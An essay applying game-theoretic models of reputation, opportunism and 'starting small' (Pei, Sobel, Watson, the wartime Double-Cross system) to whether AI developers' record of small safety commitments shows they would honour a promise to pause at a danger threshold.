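Perhaps no real firm is a committed type, and *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) leaves that type out. Every seller in the model gains by cheating a customer who trusts it, and the sellers differ only in how much they gain. A trusted seller earns 1 for bad work and 1 − θ for good work, where θ is the cost of doing the job well. Only the seller knows its own θ. The stakes are the same in every period.

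Suppose that customers gain as much from good work as they lose from bad, so they buy when good work is at least as likely as bad. They think that the seller's cost, θ, is either 0.2 or 0.6. If they knew that θ was 0.6, the seller could earn at most 0.4 per period. If it could commit to doing good work exactly half the time, the least that customers will accept, it would average 0.7. Pei shows that when customers don't know its cost, a patient seller can earn up to a fixed fraction of what it would earn with that commitment. The fraction depends only on the lowest cost that customers think possible. Here it is 8/9, so a seller with a θ of 0.6 can earn up to about 0.62. A seller with a θ of 0.2 can earn at most 0.8 and gains nothing from the customers' uncertainty.

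In the equilibria that Pei constructs, the high-cost seller earns the extra money by repeatedly building up trust and then exploiting it. When customers are almost sure that it is the low-cost type, it always does bad work. Economists call behaving worse while customers still rely on the seller's record *reputation milking*. When its reputation is lower, the high-cost seller sometimes does good work, though less often than the low-cost seller, and this lets its reputation recover. Because the low-cost seller sometimes does bad work too, customers can't treat one lapse as proof of the worst type, the way Kreps and Wilson's rivals did when the chain shared a market. Pei acknowledges that his model also allows equilibria in which customers never buy.

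His sellers can be put into the garage example by letting the stake vary. A seller with cost θ has a temptation of θ*s*, and each later job earns it 1 − θ. If cheating still loses the customers for good and δ is 0.9, it stays honest as long as

s ≤ 9(1 − θ) / θ.

At a θ of 0.5 the limit is 9, as before, and at a θ of 0.1 it is 81. Both sellers are opportunists in the strict sense, since each would cheat if the stake were large enough, but on a job with a stake of 20 only the seller with the limit of 9 would cheat. This suggests replacing the two types in premise 1 with a range of breaking points. The rest of the argument still holds, because both sellers keep their promises at a stake of 1, and a buyer can't use those promises to work out which limit a seller has.

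*Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes* (Gryglewicz and Kolb, 2022) applies its model to an online seller whose goods vary in value. An opportunistic seller gains more by failing to deliver an expensive item than a cheap one. In equilibrium, it may cheat when a sale is worth more than any it has honoured before. If it delivers, its reputation rises, and later sales below that value don't raise it further. For example, a seller that has delivered a $500 item doesn't become more trusted by delivering a thousand $50 items.

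Gryglewicz and Kolb's main model gives the opposite result. When stakes are high, a trusted firm earns more by carrying on as it is, and opportunists give up their reputations when stakes are low. Their example is oil companies that signal environmental responsibility and then cut their green projects when the oil price falls. So a valuable opportunity leads a firm to break a promise only if it adds more to the temptation than to the value of being trusted, and a powerful AI model might add to both.

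Outsiders often can't see how strong a temptation was. Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao (2014) model this in *Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations*, where the temptation varies from one encounter to the next, only the person facing it knows its strength, and each betrayal leaves a public black mark. They find that trust lasts no longer when people consider the number of past encounters as well as the number of black marks. This supports premise 3, since it gives a firm with no black marks after a hundred encounters no advantage over one with none after ten.

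An agent who could choose the order of the stakes might avoid the problem. Nicat (2022), in *Managing Reputation Incentives*, finds that the agent prefers to start with the larger stakes and let them shrink. AI developers have mostly done the opposite, making small promises come due first.

### When keeping the promise may be fatal

So far, keeping a promise has cost the owner money but has not put him out of business. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2025) studies games in which the players' actions change the chance that the game continues. A chain store might lose its position for good if it shares a market, and a price war might also put it out of business.

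In his version of the chain-store game, which has no last town, the chain earns 2 when no rival opens, 1 when it shares a market and 0 when it fights. It collects these amounts only if it survives the period, and it doesn't discount the future. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period in which no rival opens. A chain that deters every rival can then expect to earn a total of 2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 18.

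Now a rival opens. A good reputation would be worth 18 to the chain if it survived a price war. If it has an even chance of surviving one, fighting is worth half of that, or 9. If it also has an even chance of surviving each time it shares, then sharing in this town and every later one is worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 1, so it fights. But if it would survive a price war only 5 percent of the time, fighting is worth 0.9 and sharing is still worth 1. The chain then gives in, even though it cares about the distant future as much as the present, because it would probably not survive to benefit from the reputation.

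Luo gets a much more hopeful result when the chain has enough to gain by fighting, provided that rivals with the same beliefs about the chain always act alike. A weak chain would then fight any rival that opened, just as a strong one would, so no rival opens. Because the types pool forever, observers never learn which type the chain is, but they can predict its conduct as long as the payoffs stay the same. Likewise, someone who could show that the temptation at a pause threshold was below *V* wouldn't need to know an AI developer's type to predict its conduct there.

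Luo's result fails without the condition on rivals' beliefs. He constructs other equilibria in which later rivals reward the chain for revealing early that it is weak, even though doing so will probably end its business at once. He calls these equilibria "potentially pathological", but the payoffs don't rule them out.

A developer at a pause threshold could face both the garage owner's problem and the chain's. It might gain a position where it no longer needed trust if it went ahead, or fall too far behind to profit from being trusted if it stopped. Both possibilities lower *V*, so premise 4 could hold even if the model would earn only a modest amount.

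## Informants who tell the truth on small matters and lie on a large one

A developer that wants to avoid a pause could falsely report that its model has not reached the danger threshold, rather than openly break its promise. Outsiders would then have to decide how much to believe a source whose earlier reports on less important models had all been accurate.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied the problem of deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. An informant becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, not by claiming to be reliable, but an informant with bad motives can give such information too. The consequence, as Salonen and Wiberg (1987) summarise it in *Reputation Pays*, is that an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend to increase his future opportunities, and the partnership lasts until someone exploits the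 other's trust. The friend corresponds to the committed type and the enemy to the opportunist, although this opportunist does well only when the person relying on him does badly.

### A general and his informant

A simplified game shows how Sobel's idea works. A general guards two beaches that are equally likely to be raided. An informant knows which beach the raiders will attack and names one. The general sends a share of his troops to the named beach and the rest to the other. His loss is the stake *s* multiplied by the square of the share sent to the wrong beach, so misplacing all his troops is four times as bad as misplacing half. The informant is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the general's loss to be as large as possible. After each raid the general learns whether the report was true.

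With these payoffs, the general does best to send a share *q* of his troops to the named beach, where *q* is the probability that the report is true. If he is 60 percent sure of the report, he sends 60 percent of them.

Before the last raid, an enemy has no credibility to protect. If his reputation *p* is at least 1/2, he lies. The report is then true only if the informant is a friend, so the general sends a share *p* to the named beach, and a lie costs him *sp*². If the general knows that the informant is an enemy, he ignores the report, splits his troops evenly and loses *s*/4. (He does the same when *p* is below 1/2. If he expected a certain lie from the enemy, he would send most of his troops to the beach that the informant did *not* name, so the enemy mixes truth and lies until the report is useless.)

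Now suppose that there are two raids, with stakes *s*₁ and *s*₂, and that the general expects a true report of the first one from either type. He sends all his troops to the named beach. If the enemy tells the truth, the general loses nothing, the enemy's reputation stays at *p*, and his lie about the second raid costs the general *s*₂*p*². If the enemy lies about the first raid, the general loses *s*₁ at once, but he then knows that the informant is an enemy and loses only *s*₂/4 in the second. For any *p* of at least 1/2, the enemy is therefore certain to tell the truth about the first raid when

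s₁ ≤ s₂(p² − 1/4).

The left side is the temptation and the right side is the future value of trust.

Suppose the first raid has a stake of 1, the second has a stake of 10, and the informant's reputation is 0.6. An enemy who tells the truth about the first raid gains nothing from it and 3.6 from the second, while one who lies about the first gains 1 and then 2.5, a total of 3.5. The enemy therefore tells the truth about the small raid and lies about the large one. If his reputation were 0.8, the future value of trust would be 3.9 instead of 1.1, so an informant the general already trusts has more reason to stay accurate.

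When the first stake is too large for this condition to hold, the enemy lies about the first raid at least some of the time. If he mixes, the chance *q* that the first report is true has to leave him indifferent:

(2q − 1)s₁ = s₂[(p/q)² − 1/4].

The term *p*/*q* is his reputation after a true report. The equation and its limits give the following results with *p* still at 0.6 and *s*₂ at 10.

| First stake | Chance that an enemy tells the truth | Reputation after a true report | Likelihood ratio of a true report |
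|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 8 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 1.00 | unlimited |

The general learns nothing from a true report about a raid with a stake of 1, as premise 3 implies. But if the informant tells the truth when the first stake is as large as the second, the general has good reason to trust him more.

A long run of small truths is harder for the enemy to sustain than this example suggests. Even an exposed enemy costs the general a quarter of the stake in each raid, because the general has to split his troops. An enemy who tells the truth gives that up. If *k* raids with a stake of 1 come before the large one, he tells the truth about all of them only if

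s₂(p² − 1/4) ≥ 1 + (k − 1)/4.

With a reputation of 0.6 and ten small raids, the large stake must be at least 29.5 for an informant to tell the truth about the small raids and lie about the large one. This minimum does not apply to an AI developer that gives up little by keeping its small commitments, so a long record of keeping them does not require a huge prize at the end.

The general in this game never forgives a lie. In the dishonest equilibria that Best and Quigley (2017) describe, by contrast, receivers ignore a sender after they detect lies, which hurts both sides, but they later trust him again and the cycle repeats.

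### When a lie can pass for a mistake

In Sobel's model, the general can treat one false report as proof of bad faith because a friendly informant always knows the truth. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extended the model to informants whose own information may be wrong, such as company insiders and financial gurus who can make money by moving prices with misleading announcements. Because honest forecasts sometimes fail, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever becoming certain that he is dishonest.

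Suppose that the general's informant, whether friend or enemy, identifies the right beach only 80 percent of the time. A friend reports what he believes. If the general expected an enemy to do the same, one in five reports from either type would be false, so a false report would not help him distinguish an enemy from a friend. An enemy could then lie about the first raid without losing any reputation, and he would. There is therefore no equilibrium in which an enemy always tells the truth about the small raid, however large the second stake is.

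With stakes of 1 and 10 again and a starting reputation of 0.9, an enemy who always knew the right beach would never lie about the first raid. An enemy whose belief about the beach is right 80 percent of the time lies about that raid about 28 percent of the time. A false report lowers his reputation only from 0.90 to 0.83, which leaves him plenty of credibility for the large raid. His reputation rises to 0.92 if the report turns out to be true, even if he meant it as a lie and was mistaken about the beach.

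Noise therefore makes the informant less honest on small matters and each discovered falsehood less damaging to his reputation. Benabou and Laroque conclude that the public may need restrictions on trading by insiders when it can't easily verify whether they are truthful. These restrictions reduce what a liar can gain, so they work without anyone having to identify him first.

Tests of AI models can also miss dangerous abilities. If a developer reports that a model is below a threshold and the model later turns out to be above it, outsiders might be unable to tell whether the developer misled them or ran a weak test in good faith.

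### A reputation for keeping one's word

An informant reports on something he doesn't control, whereas a firm that makes a promise announces its own future conduct. In *A Reputation for Honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2020) ask when someone benefits from a reputation for doing what they announced. They mention that key staff left the investment bank First Boston for its rival Merrill Lynch in the early 1990s, after Archibald Cox Jr defaulted on a promise of high bonuses.

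The honest type in this model chooses its announcements strategically, and its only constraint is that it must then do what it announced. The opportunist has the same payoffs but can announce one thing and do another. In most earlier models, the committed types always take one particular action, such as fighting every rival.

In the main example, a firm's costs vary from period to period, and only the firm sees them. A customer who buys gains 2 from good work and loses 2 from bad work. The firm earns 2 by doing bad work for a customer who buys. Good work earns it 1 when costs are low but loses it 1 when they are high. If the customer doesn't buy, she gets nothing, and the firm gets nothing if it does bad work.

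Suppose that costs are low 80 percent of the time. A firm that protects a reputation for *always* doing good work earns 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 per period on average. If customers believe the firm's announcements, it can instead truthfully announce good work when costs are low and bad work when they are high. Customers then stay away in the high-cost periods, and the firm earns 0.8 on average.

However, customers may never come to believe it. Fudenberg and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which both types of firm announce bad work in every period and then do bad work. No customer ever buys, so the firm earns nothing even though it always keeps its word. If a firm announced good work, customers would take this as a sign that it was an opportunist trying to lure them in. An honest firm therefore avoids the announcement, so customers never see evidence against their suspicion.

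A little uncertainty about what the firm is *able* to do rules this out. Suppose that in 1 percent of periods the firm can do only good work, perhaps because an inspector is present, and in another 1 percent it can do only bad work, perhaps because a contractor is ill. The honest type must announce something it can do, so it sometimes has to announce good work, and customers can no longer treat that announcement as near-proof of dishonesty. If they still doubt the announcement, they must think there is a substantial chance that the firm will break its word, so its reputation improves when it keeps its word. This can happen only a limited number of times before customers start to believe the firm, by the same reasoning that limited the number of sceptical customers in Levine and Fudenberg's theorem. With these numbers, a sufficiently patient firm of either type earns at least 0.778 on average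 in every equilibrium.

Observers could have the same suspicion about a pause commitment if they thought only a developer with no intention of pausing would make such an extravagant promise. Honest developers would then have a reason to promise less. Fudenberg and colleagues' remedy depends on honest developers sometimes making the strong promise anyway, and on observers knowing this.

Even where the remedy works, a reputation for honesty is a poor substitute for a reputation for stopping. When good work is expensive, the honest firm announces that it will do bad work, and its record for honesty stays perfect. An honest developer that saw how much it would lose by pausing could announce that it was going ahead. Outsiders would have reason to believe the announcement, given the developer's record, but they would still face the model's risks.

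The timing also differs, since firms in the main model announce their plans after they have seen their costs, whereas a developer writes a pause commitment long before it knows what the pause would cost. Fudenberg and colleagues extend their result to firms that must announce before they know which actions will be possible, but only if every action is almost always possible and each type occasionally makes every announcement by accident. Even in this extension, firms see their costs before they announce. The theorem also does not identify the honest firms, since opportunists earn at least as much as they do.

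Some real firms may fall between those that never lie and those that lie freely. Pei (2023), in *Repeated communication with private lying costs*, makes the sender's cost of lying private information, so senders, like the sellers in his earlier model, can differ in how much temptation they resist.

### Double agents and the Normandy landings

During the Second World War, British intelligence did what the enemy does in Sobel's theory. MI5, the domestic security service, captured or recruited German spies in Britain and had them send their German controllers reports that British officials had approved. Masterman (1972) describes the operation in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, which he wrote as a secret report in 1945. He chaired the Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. The committee met weekly from January 1941 until May 1945 to weigh what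 Britain would lose by releasing a piece of true information against what it might gain from the agent later.

Masterman thought agents usually needed a long period of truthful reporting before they could pass on an important lie. His rule was "the larger the prize the higher must also be the preliminary stake". He says the stake was usually modest in practice, because MI5 established many agents without giving away anything especially secret. Between 1940 and 1945 the Germans supplied about £85,000 to maintain the agents.

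Patience also mattered, and it varied by department. Masterman expected any naval officer to press for an agent's immediate use if that might save a British ship or destroy a submarine. An MI5 officer who had spent years building up the same agent would resist until the agent could achieve something larger. Partly for this reason, Masterman argued that MI5 should control the agents. In the model's terms, he wanted the department with the higher discount factor to decide.

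The large lie came in June 1944. The Allies planned to land in Normandy and wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further north-east, at the Pas-de-Calais. According to *What's the context* (2014), an account by British government historians, double agents made the deception more credible by sending reports from imaginary networks of informants. The best-known double agent was Juan Pujol, codenamed Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* credits him with deceiving the German High Command.

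Garbo told the Germans the truth about a major event, the Normandy landing, just before he lied to them. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that he warned them hours before the first troops reached the beach, too late to help. By 9 June, German generals were demanding reinforcements for Normandy and Hitler had begun to send them. Garbo then reported that all his agents believed Normandy was a diversion and that the real attack would come at Calais. Hitler read the message, cancelled the reinforcements, and held back more than 250,000 soldiers for weeks.

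Garbo's case fits the central prediction well, because his true reports preserved his credibility until a lie could do the most damage. But the Germans' trust also came from a high prior on his honesty and a spymaster's interest in believing his own agents. Masterman found that the Germans almost never recruited a promising candidate whom the British put in their way, but showed a "childlike belief" in some agents they had found themselves. A German spymaster's prestige, and probably his income, depended on his own agents, so he would go to almost any lengths to defend them against doubts in Berlin. The general in the model has no such interest in believing his informant.

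The lie didn't end Garbo's usefulness either. Hitler awarded him the Iron Cross, according to The Cipher Brief's *Bodyguard of Lies*. According to Norman Holmes Pearson's foreword to Masterman's book, the double agents also misled the Germans about how well their V-1 and V-2 missiles were hitting London, in a bombardment that began only after the landings. But in the two-raid game, a lie is exposed as soon as the raid is over. Benabou and Laroque's version is closer to what happened, since an honest spy could have been wrong about Calais, or the Allies could have changed their plans.

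It is hard to say how much the agents' credibility affected the outcome. Ward, in *D-Day bodyguard of deception was needed to protect the plan*, points out that the Germans already leaned towards Calais because they thought the Allies needed to capture a natural port. Fake landing craft and inflatable tanks in south-east England supported the story. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational*, treats the fake army as a message in a game the two sides play once. Their interests are opposed, so in equilibrium the Germans should have ignored it, just as the general ignores a known enemy. Double agents avoid this difficulty because the receiver thinks they are on his side, but that does not explain why the dummy tanks worked.

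Masterman also warned against generalising from his success. The British could read enough intercepted messages to see that Berlin had received and believed the agents' reports, and he called the circumstances "quite extraordinary good fortune". Some agents cost a great deal and achieved nothing.

Garbo worked against the Germans from the start, whereas an AI developer shares at least some interests with the people who rely on its reports, since a disaster would harm it too. Outsiders also know who the developer is and what it stands to gain from a false report, which the Germans did not know about Garbo. But a true report can still appear to give up far more than it does. Garbo's warning on the morning of the landings concerned the most important secret of the war, but by the time he sent it, the secret was almost useless to the Germans. A developer that discloses an alarming test result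 after releasing the model may likewise be giving up much less than it seems.

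## Starting small and raising the stakes

People often test strangers with small things. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, describe a professor who moves to a new city and needs a dentist. She has a minor procedure done first and books the major work only if that goes well. She also gives several babysitters trial runs before she trusts one with a whole weekend. If premise 3 held for every small test, she would learn almost nothing from the babysitters' trial runs, because an unreliable sitter who wanted the weekend job would behave well until then.

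The economist Joel Watson worked out when small promises are a good test of a partner. In his models, the partners choose how fast the stakes rise. If the stakes rise slowly enough, an opportunist does better by cheating near the start, when cheating does little harm to the other side. Keeping even one small promise can then be strong evidence that a partner is not an opportunist.

### When a thief waits

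Suppose an employer hires a bookkeeper and gives him control of an account with $1,000 in it. She plans to raise the balance to $64,000, the amount the business needs him to handle, and then hold it there. If he steals the money, he leaves for good. His salary only just compensates him for the work, so a bookkeeper willing to steal gains nothing by staying honest except the chance to steal later.

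A thief who steals this month gets the current balance, *s*ₜ. If he waits a month he gets the next balance, *s*ₜ₊₁, which is worth δ*s*ₜ₊₁ to him now. He therefore waits when

sₜ₊₁ / sₜ > 1/δ.

With a monthly discount factor δ of 0.9, 1/δ is 1.11, so he waits if the balance will grow by more than 11 percent over the next month. If a $1,000 balance will grow by 10 percent, next month's $1,100 is worth $990 to him today, so he takes the $1,000. If it will grow by 12 percent, next month's $1,120 is worth $1,008 today, so he waits.

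The table applies this rule to five plans.

| How the balance grows | Months to reach $64,000 | When the thief steals | What he takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent a month | 86 | At once | $1,000 |
| 10 percent a month | 44 | At once | $1,000 |
| 20 percent a month | 23 | At the peak | $64,000 |
| Doubles every month | 6 | At the peak | $64,000 |
| Stays at $1,000 for a year, then jumps | 12 | At the peak | $64,000 |

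A bookkeeper who leaves the first $1,000 alone isn't following either of the two slow plans, so the likelihood ratio for those plans has no limit. A thief following any of the other three has a record that looks the same as an honest bookkeeper's until he takes everything.

An employee who is trusted with $1,000 for a year and then with $64,000 is in a similar position to a firm that files its safety reports on time and then has to decide whether to pause. On his first day, a thief values $64,000 in a year's time at about $18,000, so he waits instead of stealing the $1,000. The employer could fix this with a much longer trial. If the increase came after 40 months, the thief would value the $64,000 at less than $1,000 on his first day and would steal the $1,000 at the start.

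But a long trial protects her only from someone who was already a thief when it began. A bookkeeper who fell into debt in the 38th month would wait two months for the balance to jump, then steal $64,000. If the balance were rising by 10 percent a month instead, he would steal straight away and take about $37,000. Gradual increases keep testing him, which matters if a person's type can change, or if a company's type can change when its chief executive does.

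Patient thieves are harder to catch. If δ is 0.99, the thief waits whenever the balance will grow by more than about 1 percent in the next month. If the employer raised the balance at that rate, it would take more than 34 years to reach $64,000.

### Income from staying honest

Most opportunists also earn something while they wait. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) includes this income in a model that resembles the employer's problem. In each period, a *principal* sets a level of trust between 0 and 1, and an *agent* then cooperates or betrays the principal. If the agent cooperates, each side earns an amount equal to the level. If he betrays, he gets *x* times the level, the principal loses *c* times the level, and the relationship ends. Only the agent knows his own *x*.

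An agent who betrays now gets *x* times the current level α. If he cooperates now and betrays in the next period, he gets α now and *x* times the next level, discounted by δ. He is indifferent when

next level / current level = (x − 1) / (δx).

When *x* is very large, this limit is close to 1/δ, as it was for the thief, but a smaller *x* lowers it. If δ is 0.9, an agent with an *x* of 20 prefers to wait when the level rises by more than 5.6 percent a period. An agent with an *x* of 10 prefers to wait if the level rises at all.

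Hua and Watson call that last agent a good type, along with everyone whose *x* is lower. Honest work at full trust forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10, so these agents have no reason to betray if the level stays constant. Bad types have a higher *x* and will betray sooner or later. A good type may be an opportunist rather than a committed type, provided his temptation is no larger than *V* while the stakes hold steady. The garage owner who could double his money by cheating has an *x* of 2, so he counts as good.

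Starting small therefore removes agents who would cheat even at steady stakes, but not the garage owner. In this model it doesn't need to remove him, because the stakes stay at their maximum once they reach it, so he always has as much to lose by cheating as he could steal. If the highest stake came only once, he could act honestly at every earlier stage and still cheat at the last, as he did when a job with a stake of 20 came in among ordinary jobs.

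Within these limits, *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 2002) shows that good types can build up cooperation however pessimistic the partners are about each other at first. More pessimistic partners have to start at lower stakes. In Hua and Watson's formula for one set of payoffs, the opening level is about 30 percent of full trust when a third of agents are good, and about 17 percent when a fifth are. Reaching full trust also takes longer in the second case. But a principal who can choose only between full trust and none trusts nobody if good types are rare enough.

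In Watson's original models, both partners have doubts about each other and they set the stakes together. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that stakes rise and types separate faster than when only one side has doubts. The waiting rule suggests this is because an opportunist who waits may be betrayed first. A 10 percent monthly chance of betrayal lowers the factor by which he multiplies next month's prize from 0.9 to 0.81, so the stakes can grow by 23 percent a month before he prefers to wait.

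### Keeping to a slow plan

The weakness of the employer's slow plan is that she will want to abandon it early. Suppose she plans to raise the balance by 10 percent a month, and the bookkeeper doesn't steal the first $1,000. She concludes that he is honest, so she has no reason to spend another 43 months on small increases. She would rather give him the $64,000 now, and he would be glad to have the responsibility.

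A thief can predict this. If he expects $64,000 next month, he values it at $57,600 today, so he behaves honestly in the first month. The small test works only if he believes the employer will keep raising the balance slowly after she has stopped doubting him.

Watson's two papers reach different results because they treat renegotiation differently. In the 2002 paper, he looks for the best equilibria the partners could have, whether or not they would later want to change course. In these equilibria the partners generally start small and the types separate quickly. In the 1999 paper, he lets the partners renegotiate and imposes a strong condition on the plans that can survive this, which leaves a single path.

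Hua and Watson show how renegotiation can undo a plan for raising the stakes, because the principal may want to speed it up or slow it down. If every bad type betrays in the first period, she wants to raise the stakes faster in the second. If no bad type betrays until the stakes reach their maximum, she becomes more worried as the maximum approaches and wants to delay. In a plan that survives renegotiation, the bad types betray a few at a time, starting with those who gain most from it. The principal's confidence grows with each honest period, but she still has enough doubt that raising the stakes slowly is worthwhile.

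The level has to rise more slowly as the greediest agents leave. In one of Hua and Watson's examples, bad types have an *x* between 11.5 and 30. The level can rise by 6.8 percent a period while the agents near 30 are leaving, but by only 0.9 percent when the last bad types leave. An agent who stays through the early, faster increases has therefore shown only that he isn't among the greediest.

If the principal loses more from a betrayal than any bad type gains, she prefers all the bad types to betray in the first period, when the stakes are low. If she loses less than any of them gains, she prefers to benefit from their cooperation as the stakes rise and accept a betrayal at the top. People who rely on an AI developer's promise to pause could lose far more than the developer would gain by breaking it, so they should want the early exposure. That plan also depends most on the trusting side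 not relaxing after one good result.

Hua and Watson's main practical example is venture capital. An investor releases money in rounds, and the entrepreneur can use each round's money for the business or for private benefit. Their model predicts smaller first investments and a longer wait before a public offering when it is harder for the investor to learn about the firm. They say two empirical studies of staged financing, by Gompers and by Tian, are consistent with this. Lenders use the same method when they raise a borrower's credit limit in steps, as does the lender in a version of Sobel's theory in which loans gradually grow.

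### Trial orders and incompetent suppliers

Small tests work better when the doubt is about ability. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, cite Egan and Mody's 1992 survey of American buyers who worked with suppliers in developing countries. The buyers often began with a small order, perhaps for a simple product, to learn whether a factory's managers and workers could meet their requirements on price, quality and delivery. The buyers cared more about the people than the machines, and one said, "I do not invest in plant X but in Mr. Y."

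In Rauch and Watson's model, the buyer can invest in the large project at once, run a trial first, or look for another supplier. To see what a trial is worth in a simplified case, suppose the large project requires an investment of 100 that the buyer can't recover, and brings in 200 if the supplier turns out to be capable and nothing otherwise. The buyer puts the chance of success at 60 percent and has no other supplier available.

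Investing at once is worth 0.6 × 200 − 100, or 20. A trial that shows whether the supplier can do the work delays the project by one period but avoids the loss if the supplier can't. With δ at 0.9, running the trial first is worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 100, or 54, before subtracting the trial's cost. The buyer should therefore pay up to 34 for the trial. If the chance of success were 95 percent, investing at once would be worth 90 and running a free trial first would be worth only 85.5, so the buyer would skip the trial.

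An incapable supplier will do poor work on a small order even if he knows a large one is coming and badly wants it. He can't delay his failure the way an opportunist can delay cheating, so a small trial order can reveal incompetence even when a huge contract follows it. Rauch and Watson say that their model concerns shared uncertainty about whether the project will succeed, and that close monitoring by buyers leaves suppliers much less room for opportunism.

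Even when a small order is a test of ability, Rauch and Watson note that buyers learn more from it if it is closer to the product they eventually want in bulk. They also learn more if they send engineers to the plant, but both measures cost money. In the model, a buyer chooses how intensive a trial to pay for and spends more when the large project is more valuable, because the time lost to an inconclusive trial is then worth more.

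Safety reports can work as trial orders in this sense. A developer whose published tests are careless may not notice when a model crosses its danger threshold, and would then fail to pause even if it meant to. Good reports reduce that worry, so premise 3 is too strong if it covers competence as well as motive. But good reports don't show what a competent developer would do after finding the danger.

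### Choosing the stakes in the laboratory

In *Building rational cooperation on their own* (2019), Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson tested whether people learn to start small without being told to. Two strangers played a prisoners' dilemma twice, with a total stake of 10 tokens split between the two stages. In a stage with a stake of 4, each player could take 4 tokens or give the other player 12, so each got 12 if both gave and 4 if both took. If one took and the other gave, the taker got 16 and the giver got nothing.

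In five sessions from earlier work by Andreoni and Samuelson, a computer drew the split at random. In three new sessions, both players proposed a split and the computer used one of the two proposals. Each session had 22 participants. Seven sessions ran for 20 rounds with a new partner each round, and one of the new sessions ran for 40.

Pairs earned most when a little under two-thirds of the total stakes came in the second stage. The estimates were 64 percent when the computer chose the split and 66 percent when the players did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

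Players moved slowly towards this split. In the 20-round sessions where they could choose, 36 percent favoured a larger second stage in the first six rounds and 54 percent in the last six. In the 40-round session, the share rose from 45 to 64 percent. Only 66 people took part in these three sessions, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

Letting players choose the split also seemed to help. Over the last ten rounds, pairs earned about 10 percent more when players set the split than when the computer did. Some of the gain came from better splits, but when both stages were of similar size, pairs still earned about 19 percent more if a player had chosen the split. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that people read a sensible proposal as a sign of good character. Such a proposal can't prove good character, because in theory every type of player could make it.

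A first stage can also be too small. A selfish player who gives in a first stage worth *x*₁ loses *x*₁ tokens, and gains 3*x*₂ in the second stage if his gift persuades a partner who would otherwise have taken to give instead. The table shows how much the gift must raise the chance of this for his expected gain to exceed his loss.

| First stage | Second stage | Rise needed in the partner's chance of giving |
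|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 33 percentage points |
| 4 | 6 | 22 percentage points |
| 1 | 9 | 4 percentage points |

When only one token is at stake, almost any selfish player who hopes to influence his partner will give it up, so his partner learns very little from the gift. Andreoni and colleagues' theory likewise predicts that as more of the stake moves to the second stage, more people cooperate in the first, and their cooperation becomes a poorer guide to what they will do next.

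The experiment does not test the waiting rule, because the second stage followed so soon after the first that players had no reason to discount it. Without discounting, an opportunist like the thief would wait for any larger prize. Starting small helped because players differed in how sure they needed to be of a partner before cooperating, and a low-stakes first stage gave the hesitant ones a chance to learn whether theirs would cooperate. For longer relationships, Hua and Watson point to an experiment by Kartal, Müller and Tremewan with no fixed last round. Its players could build trust even with strong reasons for doubt, when allowed to start small and raise the stakes gradually.

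### From a safety report to a pause

Small tests of motive work best when the trusting side sets the pace and raises the stakes gradually. The employer can do both because she owns the account and can raise the balance as slowly as she likes.

The people who rely on a developer's promise to pause have much less control. A frontier developer decides when to train a more capable model, partly in response to its rivals. If that model crosses a danger threshold, the stake rises whether or not outsiders think the developer has earned more trust. Customers can buy cautiously and investors can release money in rounds, but neither limits what a model can do once it is built. A regulator that approved each large increase in capability separately would be closer to the employer's position. If the law only requires developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, developers still choose the pace.

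The steps aren't gradual either. Giving up a model costs far more than publishing a framework, and the Seoul commitments include both promises. For illustration, suppose that a developer would gain $1 million by breaking the smaller promise and $10 billion by breaking the larger one. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, the temptation could grow by at most 11 percent a year without giving an opportunist a reason to wait. Moving from one promise to the other at that rate would take 88 years.

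Publishing twelve reports a year instead of one would not let the stakes rise any faster, because the limit applies to their growth over time.

Even this comparison overstates how much the reports reveal about a developer, since it assumes that a developer gains something by not publishing. In Watson's models betrayal is tempting at every level, which is how a small stake exposes the bad types. If premise 2 is right, a developer gains nothing overall by skipping a report, so even the most impatient opportunist would publish. Promises of intermediate cost, such as delaying a profitable release by a few weeks, would give a developer more reason to defect and would make the stakes rise in smaller steps.

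Competition could help outsiders a little. A developer that fears a rival will soon take the prize has less reason to wait for a larger one, just as a partner who may be betrayed first has less reason to stay honest. The developer might then break a promise earlier, when less is at stake. But the same fear can also lower the future value of trust, and an early betrayal protects people only if the stake is still small.

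Under the waiting rule, an opportunist has a reason to delay defecting while it expects the stakes to keep growing quickly, even if they already look enormous. It loses that reason when it expects the growth to slow.

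## Defection that can be denied, and reputations that fade

Many broken promises are harder to spot than a bookkeeper emptying an account. If an engine fails a month after a service, the mechanic may have skipped the oil change, or the engine may just have been old. Game theorists use the term *imperfect monitoring* for situations in which observers see only noisy signs of whether someone kept a promise.

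Suppose engines fail soon after 10 percent of honest services and 30 percent of skimped ones. A motorist gives her garage a reputation of 0.90, so her odds that it is committed are 9 to 1, and she expects an opportunist to skimp every time. Then her engine fails:

new odds = 9 × (0.10 / 0.30) = 3.

Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a reputation of 0.75. If the customer had watched the mechanic skimp, the garage's reputation would have dropped to zero. A skimped engine runs well 70 percent of the time, and then the garage's reputation rises to 0.92.

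An opportunist who skimps only now and then is much harder to identify. The table assumes that motorists know how often an opportunist would skimp. The last column gives roughly how many services it takes for an opportunist's reputation to fall from 0.90 to 0.10.

| How often an opportunist skimps | Engines that fail | Reputation after one failure | Services until reputation reaches 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
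| Every time | 30 percent | 0.75 | 29 |
| Half the time | 20 percent | 0.82 | 99 |
| One time in ten | 12 percent | 0.88 | 2,100 |

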